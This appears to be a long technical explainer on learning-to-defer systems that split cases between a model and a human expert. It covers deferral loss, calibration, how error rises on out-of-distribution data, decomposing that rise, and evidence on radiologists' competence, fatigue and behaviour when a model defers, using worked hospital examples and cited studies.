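# Deferring to experts on out-of-distribution data: when and why error rises

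## How a deferral system chooses between a model and an expert

For each case, a deferral system either lets a machine-learning model answer or defers, which means handing the case to an expert. The expert is often a person, such as a radiologist, but may also be a panel of people or a second, larger model. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) use the same equations for human specialists and pre-trained models. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives content moderation at Facebook as a working example, in which an algorithm filters posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest.

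Dividing cases between a model and experts can produce fewer errors than giving them all to either one. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors check for damage from diabetes. Doctors erred on about 5.5% of the photographs and an algorithm on 4%. Splitting the photographs between them reduced the error to roughly 3.5%. Some of that gain came from extra effort rather than allocation, since doctors with fewer photographs to check could double up on the ones that remained.

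Deferral systems developed from the reject option, which lets a recognition system decline to answer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that the best rule is to decline when the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold. In that setting, declining incurs a fixed loss, no matter who takes the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, added a fallible decision-maker who handles the deferred cases, and named the problem "learning to defer". They proved that it reduces to the reject option when the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case. For problems with more than two labels, Mozannar and Sontag then introduced the first training method whose ideal solution is provably the best deferral rule.

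### The deferral loss and the best rule

Picture a hospital where a model reads chest scans and can pass any of them to a radiologist. Write x for the scan, y for the correct diagnosis, h(x) for the model's answer and m for the radiologist's. The deferral rule r is a function of the scan: r(x) = 0 keeps the case with the model and r(x) = 1 defers it. (Many papers call this function the rejector.) The deferral loss is the error rate of the whole system:

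L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y} ]

Here E is the average over cases, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. The second term is zero when the system keeps a scan, so only the model's mistakes count on kept scans and only the radiologist's count on deferred ones. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) still starts from this formula, six years after Mozannar and Sontag wrote it down.

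The best rule follows from taking one scan at a time, since r can take a different value on each. Call the probability that a decision-maker is right on scan x their competence, p_model(x) or p_expert(x). The expected loss on that scan is 1 − p_model(x) if the model keeps it and 1 − p_expert(x) if the radiologist gets it. Choosing the smaller of the two gives:

r*(x) = 1 if p_expert(x) ≥ p_model(x), and 0 otherwise

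An ideal model would always answer with the most probable diagnosis given the scan. The radiologist can still do better if she has information outside the scan, such as the patient's history. She can also do better than a real model without that information, because real models fall short of the ideal.

If the expert's time has a price c, the system should defer only when p_expert(x) − p_model(x) exceeds c. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under mild conditions, capping the deferral rate (the share of cases sent to the expert) is equivalent to setting such a price. The paper also derives the loss from a wrong allocation. When the expert is free, this loss is the gap between p_expert(x) and p_model(x), so it is small when the two are nearly equal.

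In an invented example, three quarters of the hospital's scans show adults and a quarter show children. The radiologist, an adult specialist, is right on 96% of adult scans and 72% of children's. The model is right on 88% of adult scans and 80% of children's. Working alone, the radiologist would err on 10% of all scans and the model on 14%. The best rule sends her the adult scans and leaves the children's to the model, which gives a deferral loss of 8%.

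A simpler and very common scheme defers whenever the model is unsure, regardless of how well the expert would do. In this hospital the model is least sure about children, so a rule that defers its least certain quarter of cases sends the radiologist the children's scans, which she reads badly. The system then errs on 16% of cases, more than either the model or the radiologist would alone. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma and a doctor who is even worse at it. The model should answer in these cases even though it is unsure.

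Deferring when the model is uncertain often works well in practice, and Jitkrittum and colleagues explain why. It does as well as the best rule whenever ranking cases by the model's confidence gives the same order as ranking them by the model's advantage over the expert. This condition holds if the expert is equally reliable on every case, but may not if the expert is a specialist. It also fails when some cases have labels so noisy that the expert can do no better than chance, because the model is unsure on those cases and deferring them wastes the expert's time.

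### Learning how competent the expert is

The hospital has to estimate from records how competent the model and the radiologist each are. Each record usually contains the scan, the correct diagnosis and the radiologist's answer. With enough of these records, the hospital can learn which kinds of scans she tends to read correctly without knowing how she reasons.

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more label. If a classifier chooses among K diagnoses for a scan, they add an output meaning "defer to the radiologist", and a softmax function turns the K + 1 scores into positive shares that sum to one. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the share on the correct diagnosis plus, for scans the radiologist read correctly, the negative logarithm of the share on "defer". Only the scans she read correctly therefore push the defer score up. After training, the system gives the diagnosis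 with the highest score, or passes the scan to her if "defer" scores highest. Because the model learns to diagnose and to defer at the same time, it can be less accurate on scans she handles well and use its capacity on the others.

Raghu and colleagues instead trained separate predictors of the algorithm's error and the doctors' error, and compared the two. Mozannar and Sontag object that a model trained without regard to the expert may fit cases the expert can handle at the expense of cases the expert can't. Their toy example has two groups of cases and a linear classifier. A line fitted to all the cases will probably not separate the classes properly in either group, whereas a line fitted only to the group the expert does not cover reaches the lowest achievable error. The objection matters most when the model or the dataset is small.

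Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, have since revived the case for separation, at least where there are several experts to choose from. The best rule then finds the most competent expert for the case and defers if that expert is more likely to be right than the model. In Mozannar and Sontag's joint scheme, all outputs are shares of one total, so adding an expert who duplicates another changes every share, though the best decision stays the same. A newer joint loss lowers the scores of experts who were right if another expert scored higher. Montreuil and colleagues keep a softmax for the diagnoses and give each expert an independent output between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the expert is right. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, their loss outperformed the standard joint one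 in all 36 matched comparisons. It is still unclear whether the advantage carries over to fields such as radiology.

A hospital that has bought a finished model may be unable to retrain it. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) address this in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* by fitting the deferral rule after the model is trained. They estimate the probability of each label and the expert's error rate, then defer when the model's estimated error is at least the expert's plus a penalty for asking. The penalty can be changed later without retraining. Their second motive was that the joint losses produced noticeably worse models when asking the expert carried a fixed penalty.

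### Why the estimates must be calibrated

Most of these methods end by comparing two estimated probabilities, which are usually expected to be calibrated. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) explains that if the system gives the expert a 70% chance of being right, the expert should be right in about 70 out of 100 such cases.

The original joint method does badly on this test. In its ideal solution, the share on "defer" is p / (1 + p), where p is the expert's competence, so dividing the share by one minus the share gives p. An expert who is always right has a share of exactly one half. Any larger share implies a competence above 100%, and the training does not prevent this. Verma and Nalisnick tried the method on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, with a simulated expert who was good at half the categories. The estimated competence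 exceeded 100% on 39.4% of the test images.

Even after estimates above 100% were rounded down to 100%, the average gap between the expert's estimated and actual competence was 7.58 percentage points. Their own version, which makes a separate yes-or-no estimate for each label and for the defer option, reduced the gap to 3.01 points. In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) later traced the fault to the loss, which treats "defer" as interchangeable with the ordinary labels. They fixed the softmax method by giving the expert's accuracy its own bounded term. An estimate of 130% can still lead to the right decision, because the decision depends only on the comparison between model and expert, but it can't tell a hospital how often its radiologist will be wrong.

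Calibration on average is not enough either. Suppose the system put the radiologist's competence at 90% for every scan. The estimate would be perfectly calibrated, because she is right on 90% of all scans, but the rule would send her every scan, including the children's, and the deferral loss would be 10% instead of 8%. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that a rule built on calibrated estimates reaches the lowest possible loss only if the groups over which those estimates average separate the cases where the expert is better from those where the model is better. More fine-grained expert knowledge may require finer groups. If the radiologist relies on something the system cannot observe, such as a conversation with the patient, a rule based on the scan can only average over it, and will generally send some patients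 to the wrong reader.

### What happens when the data change

In-distribution cases come from the same source as the data used to build the system, such as next month's scans from the same machine at the same hospital. Out-of-distribution (OOD) cases come from a different source, such as a hospital abroad with different equipment and patients.

The data can differ through covariate shift, where the mix of cases changes but each decision-maker's competence on a given case does not. For example, if the hospital takes over a children's clinic, children might go from a quarter of its scans to three quarters. The radiologist would still read adult scans as well as before, and children's scans as badly.

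Competence shift means that a decision-maker's accuracy on the same kind of case changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly clear) fell from 82.74% early in the morning to 71.70% by late morning. A frozen model can also suffer competence shift if the right answers change. For example, a new disease might cause the kind of lung shadow that used to indicate pneumonia.

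The usual machine-learning definitions of shift don't mention an expert. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs and concept drift as a change in the relation between inputs and correct labels. A tired radiologist is a case of competence shift without concept drift, because the correct diagnosis for each scan stays the same. Checking only the labels would miss her decline. Mou and colleagues note that most existing methods assume the expert's reliability is constant.

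Every method of training a deferral rule rests on the rarely stated premise that an estimate of competence applies only to the data it came from. If the rule uses the flat 90% figure at the children's clinic, it still sends the radiologist every scan, although she is now right on only 78% of them. The system then errs on 22% of cases, where the best rule would err on 16%, even though neither she nor the model has become worse at reading scans of adults or of children. Separate estimates for the two groups would have kept the allocation right, but the deferral loss would still have doubled from 8% to 16%, so a rise in loss on new data (the OOD gap) does not by itself prove that the rule is at fault. The finer estimates do not protect against competence shift, because they describe the radiologist as she was when the hospital collected its records.

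Narasimhan and colleagues prove that, when deferring to the expert carries no penalty, the loss of their fitted rule exceeds the best possible loss by at most the sum of two terms. The first is the average error in the estimated label probabilities, summed over labels. The second is twice the average error in the estimate of the expert's error rate. Both averages are taken over the cases the system receives in use. Good data from the home hospital can keep both terms small there. The bound still holds at another hospital, but its size there is unknown.

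Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that a conditional probability is arbitrary outside the range of the original data, because any value there fits that data equally well. If the hospital's records contain no newborns, they are consistent with a radiologist who reads newborns' scans perfectly and with one who guesses. The software will still produce a competence estimate for a newborn's scan, but that number reflects how the estimator extrapolates. It is not evidence about the radiologist unless some further assumption connects newborns to the patients she has already seen.

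## Measuring how much error rises on new data

The OOD gap is the deferral loss on the new data minus the deferral loss on the original data, under the same deferral rule. A positive gap means error has risen, but it takes separate measurements to determine whether the expert's competence is the cause or whether another rule would do better.

Suppose a hospital splits its chest scans between a radiologist and a model. Routine scans (type A) make up 90%, and scans of patients who have had chest surgery (type B) make up 10%. The model errs on 5% of type A and 40% of type B, while the radiologist errs on 10% of type A and 15% of type B. The rule leaves type A to the model and defers type B to the radiologist. The deferral loss is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6.0%. If the model answered everything, the error would be 8.5%, so deferral reduces error by 2.5 percentage points.

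The hospital then uses the system at a second site that treats more surgical patients, keeping the same rule and the same radiologist. The deferral loss there is 25.2%, an OOD gap of 19.2 points.

### Splitting the gap into three parts

We can account for the gap by changing one thing at a time. At the second site, 60% of scans are type A and 40% are type B. If only this mix changed, the deferral loss would be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9.0%. The model and the radiologist would each be as accurate on each type as before. The deferral rule would also still be the best one, because the model would still do better than the radiologist on type A and worse on type B.

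The expert's error on type B also rises at the second site, from 15% to 45%, which brings the deferral loss to 21.0%. The model's error on type A rises from 5% to 12%, which brings the loss to 25.2%. The gap of 19.2 points consists of 3.0 from the change in mix, 12.0 from the expert's higher error and 4.2 from the model's.

For any number of types, write w for a type's share of the original cases and e for the error rate of whoever the rule assigns to that type, with w′ and e′ for the new data. Then:

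OOD gap = Σ (w′ − w) · e  [all types]
 + Σ w′ · (e′ − e)  [deferred types: the expert]
 + Σ w′ · (e′ − e)  [kept types: the model]

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for this kind of split in 1955, to separate the effect of a population's age structure from the effect of its death rates at each age. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, point out that her method needs only each group's share of the population and its rate. A hospital could therefore compute the split from summary tables without releasing patient records.

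The three parts always add up to the gap, but their sizes depend on the order of the changes. If the two error rates had changed before the mix did, the radiologist's decline would have affected only 10% of scans and added 3.0 points to the gap instead of 12.0. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) deal with this by averaging each change's effect over every possible order, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value. In this example, Kitagawa's own formula, which averages the old and new weights, gives the same result. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) instead compare old and new error on an intermediate mix that gives more weight to cases common in both datasets. With their preferred weights, that mix would be about 82% type A and 18% type B.

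| How the 19.2 points are split | Mix | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix changes first | 3.0 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Error rates change first | 9.9 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Average over all orders | 6.45 | 7.5 | 5.25 |
| Intermediate mix of Cai and colleagues | 8.0 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

For a hospital deciding what to repair, changing the mix first is the most useful convention. Error at the second site would fall by 12.0 points if the radiologist's error on type B went back to 15%, and by 4.2 points if the model recovered on type A. The 3.0 points are the rise the hospital could have predicted before opening the site, from its old error rates and the new mix. The average over all orders is fairer in a formal sense, but no actual repair at the second site would lower error by 7.5 points. Whichever convention the hospital picks, it has to use the same one each time, or the parts will change even when the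 error rates and the mix have not.

### Whether the expert's competence is the cause

The expert's part of the gap is the largest, which suggests that the radiologist reads type B scans less accurately than before. That may be wrong if type B is too broad. Suppose it covers patients who have had a familiar operation, where she errs on 10% of scans, and patients who have had an unfamiliar one, where she errs on 60%. At the original hospital, the unfamiliar operation accounts for 10% of type B, so her error on type B is 15%. If that share is 70% at the second site, her error there is 45%, even though she reads both kinds of scan as well as before. Splitting type B by operation would move all 12.0 points from the expert's part to the mix.

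The same arithmetic works if the two groups are healthy and diseased patients. If a radiologist wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients and misses 60% of diseased ones, her error on type B rises from 15% to 45% when the share of patients with the disease rises from 10% to 70%. Her skill at recognising the disease has not changed, but the deferral rule can't sort scans by diagnosis because the diagnosis isn't known yet. Zhang and colleagues use a simple model to show that a change in the frequency of the labels and a change in the frequency of the inputs can produce an identical drop in performance. It is generally impossible to distinguish the two from the data alone, so their method requires the user to supply a diagram of what causes what.

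Splitting the error by type also requires an old error rate for every type, and the original hospital has none for kinds of patient it never scanned. Cai and colleagues therefore compare old and new error only where the two datasets overlap, and put the loss on rare or unseen cases in a separate term. They argue that the remedy should depend on the source of the loss. If the new data contains more cases of a known hard type, reweighting the old data and refitting may be enough. If error changes on the same cases, the model may need new labels or extra inputs. Unseen cases require collecting new examples. Their work concerns a single model, but the advice also applies to a deferral system, where the examples must include the expert's answers.

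### Whether deferral still helps

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, prove that the accuracy a system gains by deferring equals the share of cases it defers times the expert's average advantage over the model on those cases. At the original hospital, this is 10% × (40 − 15), a gain of 2.5 points. After all three changes, it is 40% × (40 − 45), a loss of 2 points. Error at the second site would be 23.2% without deferral, and deferring adds 2 points to it.

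| | Deferral loss | Error with no deferral | Error under the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 6.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |
| New mix | 9.0% | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| New mix, expert worse on B | 21.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| New mix, expert worse on B, model worse on A | 25.2% | 23.2% | 22.0% |

When only the mix changes, the deferral loss rises by half, but deferral saves 10 points instead of 2.5. A manager who responded to the rise by switching deferral off would more than double the error. The reversal comes entirely from the radiologist's decline on type B. The model's decline on type A makes the system worse but doesn't change the value of deferring, since the model handles those scans either way.

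Deferral can also improve average accuracy without clearly helping every group. On chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues found that deferral clearly improved accuracy for male patients, while the smaller improvement for female patients was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A hospital with enough data should therefore compute the gain for each group it cares about.

### Misallocation loss

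Misallocation loss is the deferral loss of the rule in use minus the lowest loss any rule could reach on the same data. At the second site, the best rule is the reverse of the current one. Under it, the radiologist reads type A, where she errs on 10% of scans and the model on 12%, and the model reads type B, where it errs on 40% and she errs on 45%. The loss would then be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22.0%, which makes the misallocation loss 3.2 points. Type A contributes 1.2 points (60% × 2) and type B contributes 2.0 (40% × 5).

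Even a perfect deferral rule would leave 16.0 points of the 19.2-point gap. The radiologist's decline on type B scans accounts for 12.0 points, but giving those scans to the model reduces the gap by only 2.0 points because the model is bad at them too. To reduce the gap further, the hospital would have to improve the model, retrain the radiologist or find another expert.

Misallocation loss can also be positive when the OOD gap is zero. A third site could have the original mix and the original error rates, except that the model errs on only 5% of its type B scans. The deferral loss would still be 6.0%, because the rule would still send those scans to the radiologist. Keeping every scan with the model would lower the loss to 5.0%. The hospital could not tell from its overall error rate that one percentage point of the error was avoidable.

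The best rule at the second site defers 60% of scans, which may be more than the radiologist can read. The current rule defers 40%, already four times the original rate. If she can read no more than 40%, the best option is for her to read two thirds of the type A scans, for a loss of 22.4%. Of the 3.2 points, 2.8 therefore come from deferring the wrong scans and 0.4 from deferring too few. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar division for people who choose whether to follow an AI's recommendation, separating the loss from following it too often or too rarely from the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. Its measure of reliance counts only the cases where the person and the AI disagree. A deferral rule is applied before the expert's answer is known, so the deferral rate replaces that measure here.

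*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) makes a similar separation for classifiers that can abstain. It divides the shortfall from an ideal selector into label noise, limits of the model, errors in ranking the cases and sampling error. Misallocation corresponds most closely to the ranking errors, which a better selection rule could remove without changing the model.

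Counting the cases where the expert was wrong and the model happened to be right overstates misallocation. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe an ideal rule that defers exactly when the model is wrong and the expert is right, but it needs to know the correct answer in advance. If the model and the radiologist made their mistakes independently, this rule would err on about 1% of scans at the original hospital. The hospital's rule would appear to waste about 5 points by comparison, although no usable rule could do better with the information available. Guo and colleagues object for much the same reason to the usual definition of "appropriate reliance", which is following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

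But the misallocation loss depends heavily on the information available to the best rule. Suppose type B does mix a familiar operation with an unfamiliar one, and the model errs on 40% of both. A rule that used each patient's operation would send type A and the familiar type B cases to the radiologist and leave the unfamiliar ones to the model. The loss would fall to 18.4%, and the current rule's misallocation loss would be 6.8 points instead of 3.2. A reported misallocation loss is therefore hard to interpret without the list of features that the best rule was allowed to use.

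### Which answers the hospital needs to collect

The model's accuracy on the cases it keeps is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor guide to the OOD gap. In the example, this accuracy stays at 95% when the mix of cases changes and the radiologist gets worse, while the deferral loss rises from 6.0% to 21.0%. When the model's error on type A also rises, accuracy on kept cases falls by 7 points, far less than the 19.2-point rise in the loss. Accuracy on kept cases can even improve while the system gets worse, if the rule starts deferring more of the hard cases to an expert who can't handle them.

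*A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, by Konuk, Welch and colleagues, shows that if the error measure ignores the cases a model refers to a doctor, referring more cases always seems to help, and the best policy seems to be to refer everything. The paper instead counts the doctor's errors as well as the model's, and plots the total against the share of cases the model keeps. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) cites a US government investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that found 16 incidents in which the software handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash. A safety record that covered only the time when Autopilot was in control would leave those crashes out.

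To measure the OOD gap, the hospital needs the correct diagnosis for a random sample of new scans, both kept and deferred, and the answer the system gave for each. If it samples the two groups separately, it must weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all new scans. For the three-part split, it also needs each scan's type and the old error rates for those types. Neither calculation requires anyone to read a scan twice.

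To find out whether deferral helps, the hospital also needs the model's answers on deferred scans. These are usually easy to get, since the model can run in the background on every scan. If a vendor refuses to release them, Palomba and colleagues offer a partial substitute for systems that defer whenever a score passes a threshold. Cases just above and just below the threshold should be similar, so a jump in accuracy at that point measures the effect of deferring. The estimate holds only near the threshold, and it assumes that neither the model's accuracy nor the expert's would jump there anyway, which the hospital may be able to disprove from data but can't confirm.

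Measuring misallocation loss requires the expert's answers on the scans the model kept too, and an ordinary deployment never collects these. Mou and colleagues test expert drift under the same restriction. Their system gets feedback on whether the expert was right only for deferred cases, and that feedback may be late or wrong. At the second site, the hospital can learn that the radiologist is now worse than the model on type B, which accounts for 2.0 points of misallocation loss. It can't learn that she is better on type A, because she never reads those scans. Based on the hospital's records, she might get all of them right or all of them wrong, so the total could be anywhere from 2.0 to 9.2 points. Without new data, only further assumptions could narrow that range, such as those behind the smoothness bounds that infer an expert's error from similar cases.

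Choe and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a model that abstains. If it always abstains on some kind of case, nobody can estimate its accuracy there from the answers it gives. Estimation becomes possible if the model answers a random fraction of those cases, and they suggest that regulators require vendors to allow this. A deferral system can do the equivalent by sending the radiologist a random sample of the scans the rule would have left to the model. Konuk and colleagues could draw their curves because about 14 doctors had assessed each ultrasound examination in their data, whether or not a model would have referred it. They also warn that a threshold chosen on the original data may not suit unfamiliar cases, and recommend resetting it with data collected in the new setting.

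Some quantities take far more data to estimate than others. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes that many methods for splitting a performance gap give no confidence intervals, which matter most when labelled cases are scarce. At the second site, a random sample of 100 scans would put the deferral loss between roughly 17% and 34%, enough to show that it has risen from 6%. Showing that the radiologist is worse than the model on type B, a difference of 5 points, would take about 750 deferred scans if the two make mistakes independently. Showing that she is better on type A, by 2 points, would take about 1,900 scans that the rule would normally leave to the model. She may not have time to read that many for an improvement of 1.2 points. But if she read 300 of them and erred on 10%, and the other error rates were known, the possible range for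 the misallocation loss would narrow from 2.0–9.2 points to about 2.0–5.2.

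## Finding out whether a human expert is still competent

A hospital that opens a second site will probably estimate a radiologist's competence there from her records at the first. The estimate can be wrong because the new site's scans are unfamiliar to her, because her performance has changed since the hospital collected those records, or because she decides differently when a model defers a case to her. The hospital can't tell from the error rate alone which cause is responsible. Depending on the cause, it might have to train her on the new scans, change her hours, or change what the screen shows when the model defers.

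### Whether people cope better with unfamiliar cases

Some deferral systems send out-of-distribution cases to a person on the assumption that people generalise better than models. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) do this in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*. Pearson (2024) does the same for bank fraud detection in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, arguing that people can draw on wider context. Gao and colleagues cite Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2019), who found that people outperformed algorithms at pricing quotes with unusual features. They also cite an experiment on distorted photographs as evidence that models do poorly on new data.

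Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, showed people each photograph for a fifth of a second and asked them to pick one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog or chair. Three well-known neural networks did the same task. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. On the other distortions, such as blur, noise and rotation, people were more accurate, sometimes by a wide margin. But networks trained on one distortion beat people on it, while still failing on others. One that had learned to handle salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) did no better than chance on another kind of noise that looks much the same to a person.

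Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested a milder and more natural shift. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and ImageNetV2 is a newer collection that other researchers gathered by closely following the same procedure. Five trained people lost at most 0.9 percentage points of accuracy between the two, while the three models listed beside them lost 5.3 to 8.4. The best of those models beat the weakest person on the original photographs, by 95.5% to 91.9%. On the new ones the person led by 91.1% to 89.6%, a lead within sampling error. A deferral rule based on the original averages would have left every photograph to the model. The five people were the paper's own authors, and three of them had annotated the test photographs months earlier. Memory doesn't explain the result, because the two who had never seen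 the photographs lost only 0.9 and 0.7 points.

Models have since caught up. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six artificial distortions that are rare even among photographs from the web, at strengths ranging from barely affecting recognition to making it almost impossible. Nineteen people had 2.5 seconds to look at each image, then chose among 16 categories. The table shows the share of images recognised by the average person, by ResNet-50 (a smaller network trained only on ImageNet) and by EVA-G, the model with the best overall score.

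| Distortion | Average person | ResNet-50 | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other pictures | 50.8% | 28.0% | 48.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 18.8% | 53.6% |
| Digital glitches | 71.0% | 20.8% | 70.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1% | 23.4% | 97.2% |
| Overlaid shapes | 34.3% | 21.2% | 81.0% |
| Overlaid stickers | 29.1% | 7.0% | 53.4% |
| Average | 47.0% | 19.9% | 67.5% |

Whether unfamiliar images should go to a person depends on the model. People do better than ResNet-50, but the average person only roughly matches EVA-G on mosaics and glitches and does far worse when something covers the object. Even the top scorers on each distortion averaged only 55.2%. Li and colleagues suspect that the strong models rely partly on background details still visible around the object, which might not help if the background changes too. None of the tested models is newer than 2024,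 so current ones probably do better still.

People also lose a good deal of accuracy on distorted images. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier human data covering 65 combinations of distortion and strength. Only 7 showed no statistically significant change in accuracy. Each combination had just four participants, so even those 7 could hide a small loss. In 11 of the 65, people did not do detectably better than guessing. At moderate difficulty, the images people got wrong matched those other people got wrong more closely than those models got wrong. If radiologists behave similarly, a panel of them will correct fewer of one another's mistakes on unfamiliar scans than its size suggests.

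An expert who loses less accuracy than a model on new data may still be less accurate than the model, or not accurate enough to rely on. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner. On scans from the old one, the radiologist is right 90% of the time and the model 96%. On scans from the new one, she is right 84% of the time and the model 87%. She has lost 6 points and the model 9, so she generalises better, yet deferring all the new scans to her would add 3 errors per hundred. If the model had fallen to 70% instead, deferring to her would be correct, but she would still misdiagnose 16 patients in every hundred.

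None of these image experiments tested a clinician on an unfamiliar scanner, population or disease. Most people have practised recognising dogs and chairs from odd angles and in bad light all their lives, while a radiologist's skill comes from a much narrower range of images. The little evidence here on how clinicians' performance varies by type of case comes from familiar work. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (2023), specialists and doctors still in training had similar overall rates of missed fractures and false alarms, but competence varied by body part. A hospital can't assume that a senior radiologist's average accuracy carries over to a kind of scan she rarely reads.

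### Whether the person has changed

Competence can also shift when the cases stay the same. *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020), the mammography study mentioned earlier, analysed readings from workshops where a third of the test cases showed cancer. Specificity had fallen 11 points by late morning, rose to 81.39% between 2 and 4 pm, then fell to 73.95% between 4 and 6 pm. Steady tiring would not produce that pattern. The radiologists' success at locating cancers did not change significantly over the day.

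If sensitivity (the share of cancers found) stayed the same, the late-morning fall in specificity would lower accuracy by about 7 points on this test set, where two thirds of the cases were healthy, and by almost the full 11 points in routine screening, where nearly everyone is healthy. But the study seems to have compared different radiologists at different hours rather than following each one through a day. Alshabibi and colleagues adjusted for experience and specialist training, but other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

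Other studies of working hours give mixed results:

- An earlier conference paper reported no effect, as its title states: *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection* (2011).
- Readers in the fracture study made no significantly greater number of errors on evening or night shifts.
- Becker, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting*, found that suspicion scores rose through the day across 35,004 readings by 26 radiologists. The rise was 0.005 points an hour on a five-point scale, or 0.05 over ten hours, and they did not check the scores against diagnoses.
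- In a study of 3D mammography reported in AuntMinnie's *Time of day may increase odds of DBT recalls*, the odds of calling a woman back for more tests rose by 7% with each additional hour.
- Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, examined 2.9 million routine screen readings in Norway. After adjustment for the time of day, both correct and false alarms became less common later in a batch of images.

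A hospital therefore shouldn't build an 11-point late-morning fall into its own estimates. The direction of the change also varies, since radiologists flagged more women as the day went on in one study and fewer as the batch went on in another. Some of these changes may reflect how readily a reader flags a patient rather than how well she can tell healthy from diseased, and an accuracy figure alone can't separate the two.

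Accuracy can change greatly within a single session, though this is rare. Mou and colleagues looked for such changes in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 paid online workers each labelled 200 small photographs. Average accuracy was 94.9%. For 18 workers, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first hundred photographs to the second, and nine of those workers had passed the dataset's checks for inattention. One of them got nine of the ten checks right, but their accuracy fell to about 15% for a stretch in the middle of the session before recovering. Harder images were not the cause, because other workers labelled the same photographs accurately.

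Nine workers out of 2,571 is about one in 290, and chance may explain a few of them. A worker who is steadily right 85% of the time would show a fall in accuracy that large by luck in roughly one session in 50, while one who is right 95% of the time would almost never show it. Still, the inattention checks clearly missed some real lapses, and a hospital that tests its radiologist with a few easy scans each week could miss similar lapses.

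A decline in an expert's competence should change who answers only if the expert becomes less accurate than the model. In the first hospital example, the radiologist was right on 96% of adult scans and the model on 88%. If fatigue lowers her accuracy to 90%, the system makes more errors but should still send her those scans, whereas at 85% it should stop. For their simulated radiologist, Mou and colleagues took the pattern of change over the working week from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, and the range of accuracy from real radiologists reading chest X-rays. The resulting drift was too small to change who should answer, so they multiplied the swings within each day by three or six. Their test shows how a rule that tracks drift copes with an extreme case, but ordinary fatigue may often not change who should answer.

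### Whether deferral changes how the person decides

Simulations of deferral usually reuse the answers experts gave when working alone, assuming that the experts would answer deferred cases the same way. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) states a similar assumption for a related setting, where the person chooses whether to rely on the AI. It assumes that the person's own way of predicting stays the same when they work with the AI, but notes that a heavy patient load might change an expert's accuracy.

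Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each contributing, then chose treatments. Each clinician handled three patients without AI and then six with a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all the predictions or a version that replaced the bad ones with the message "the model defers to you". They hand-picked 28 of the 135 predictions to hide, and the model was right on only 10% of those 28.

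The table shows how clinicians did on those 28 judgements, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
| Correct treatments | 64% (54–73) | 53% (42–63) | 58% (47–67) |
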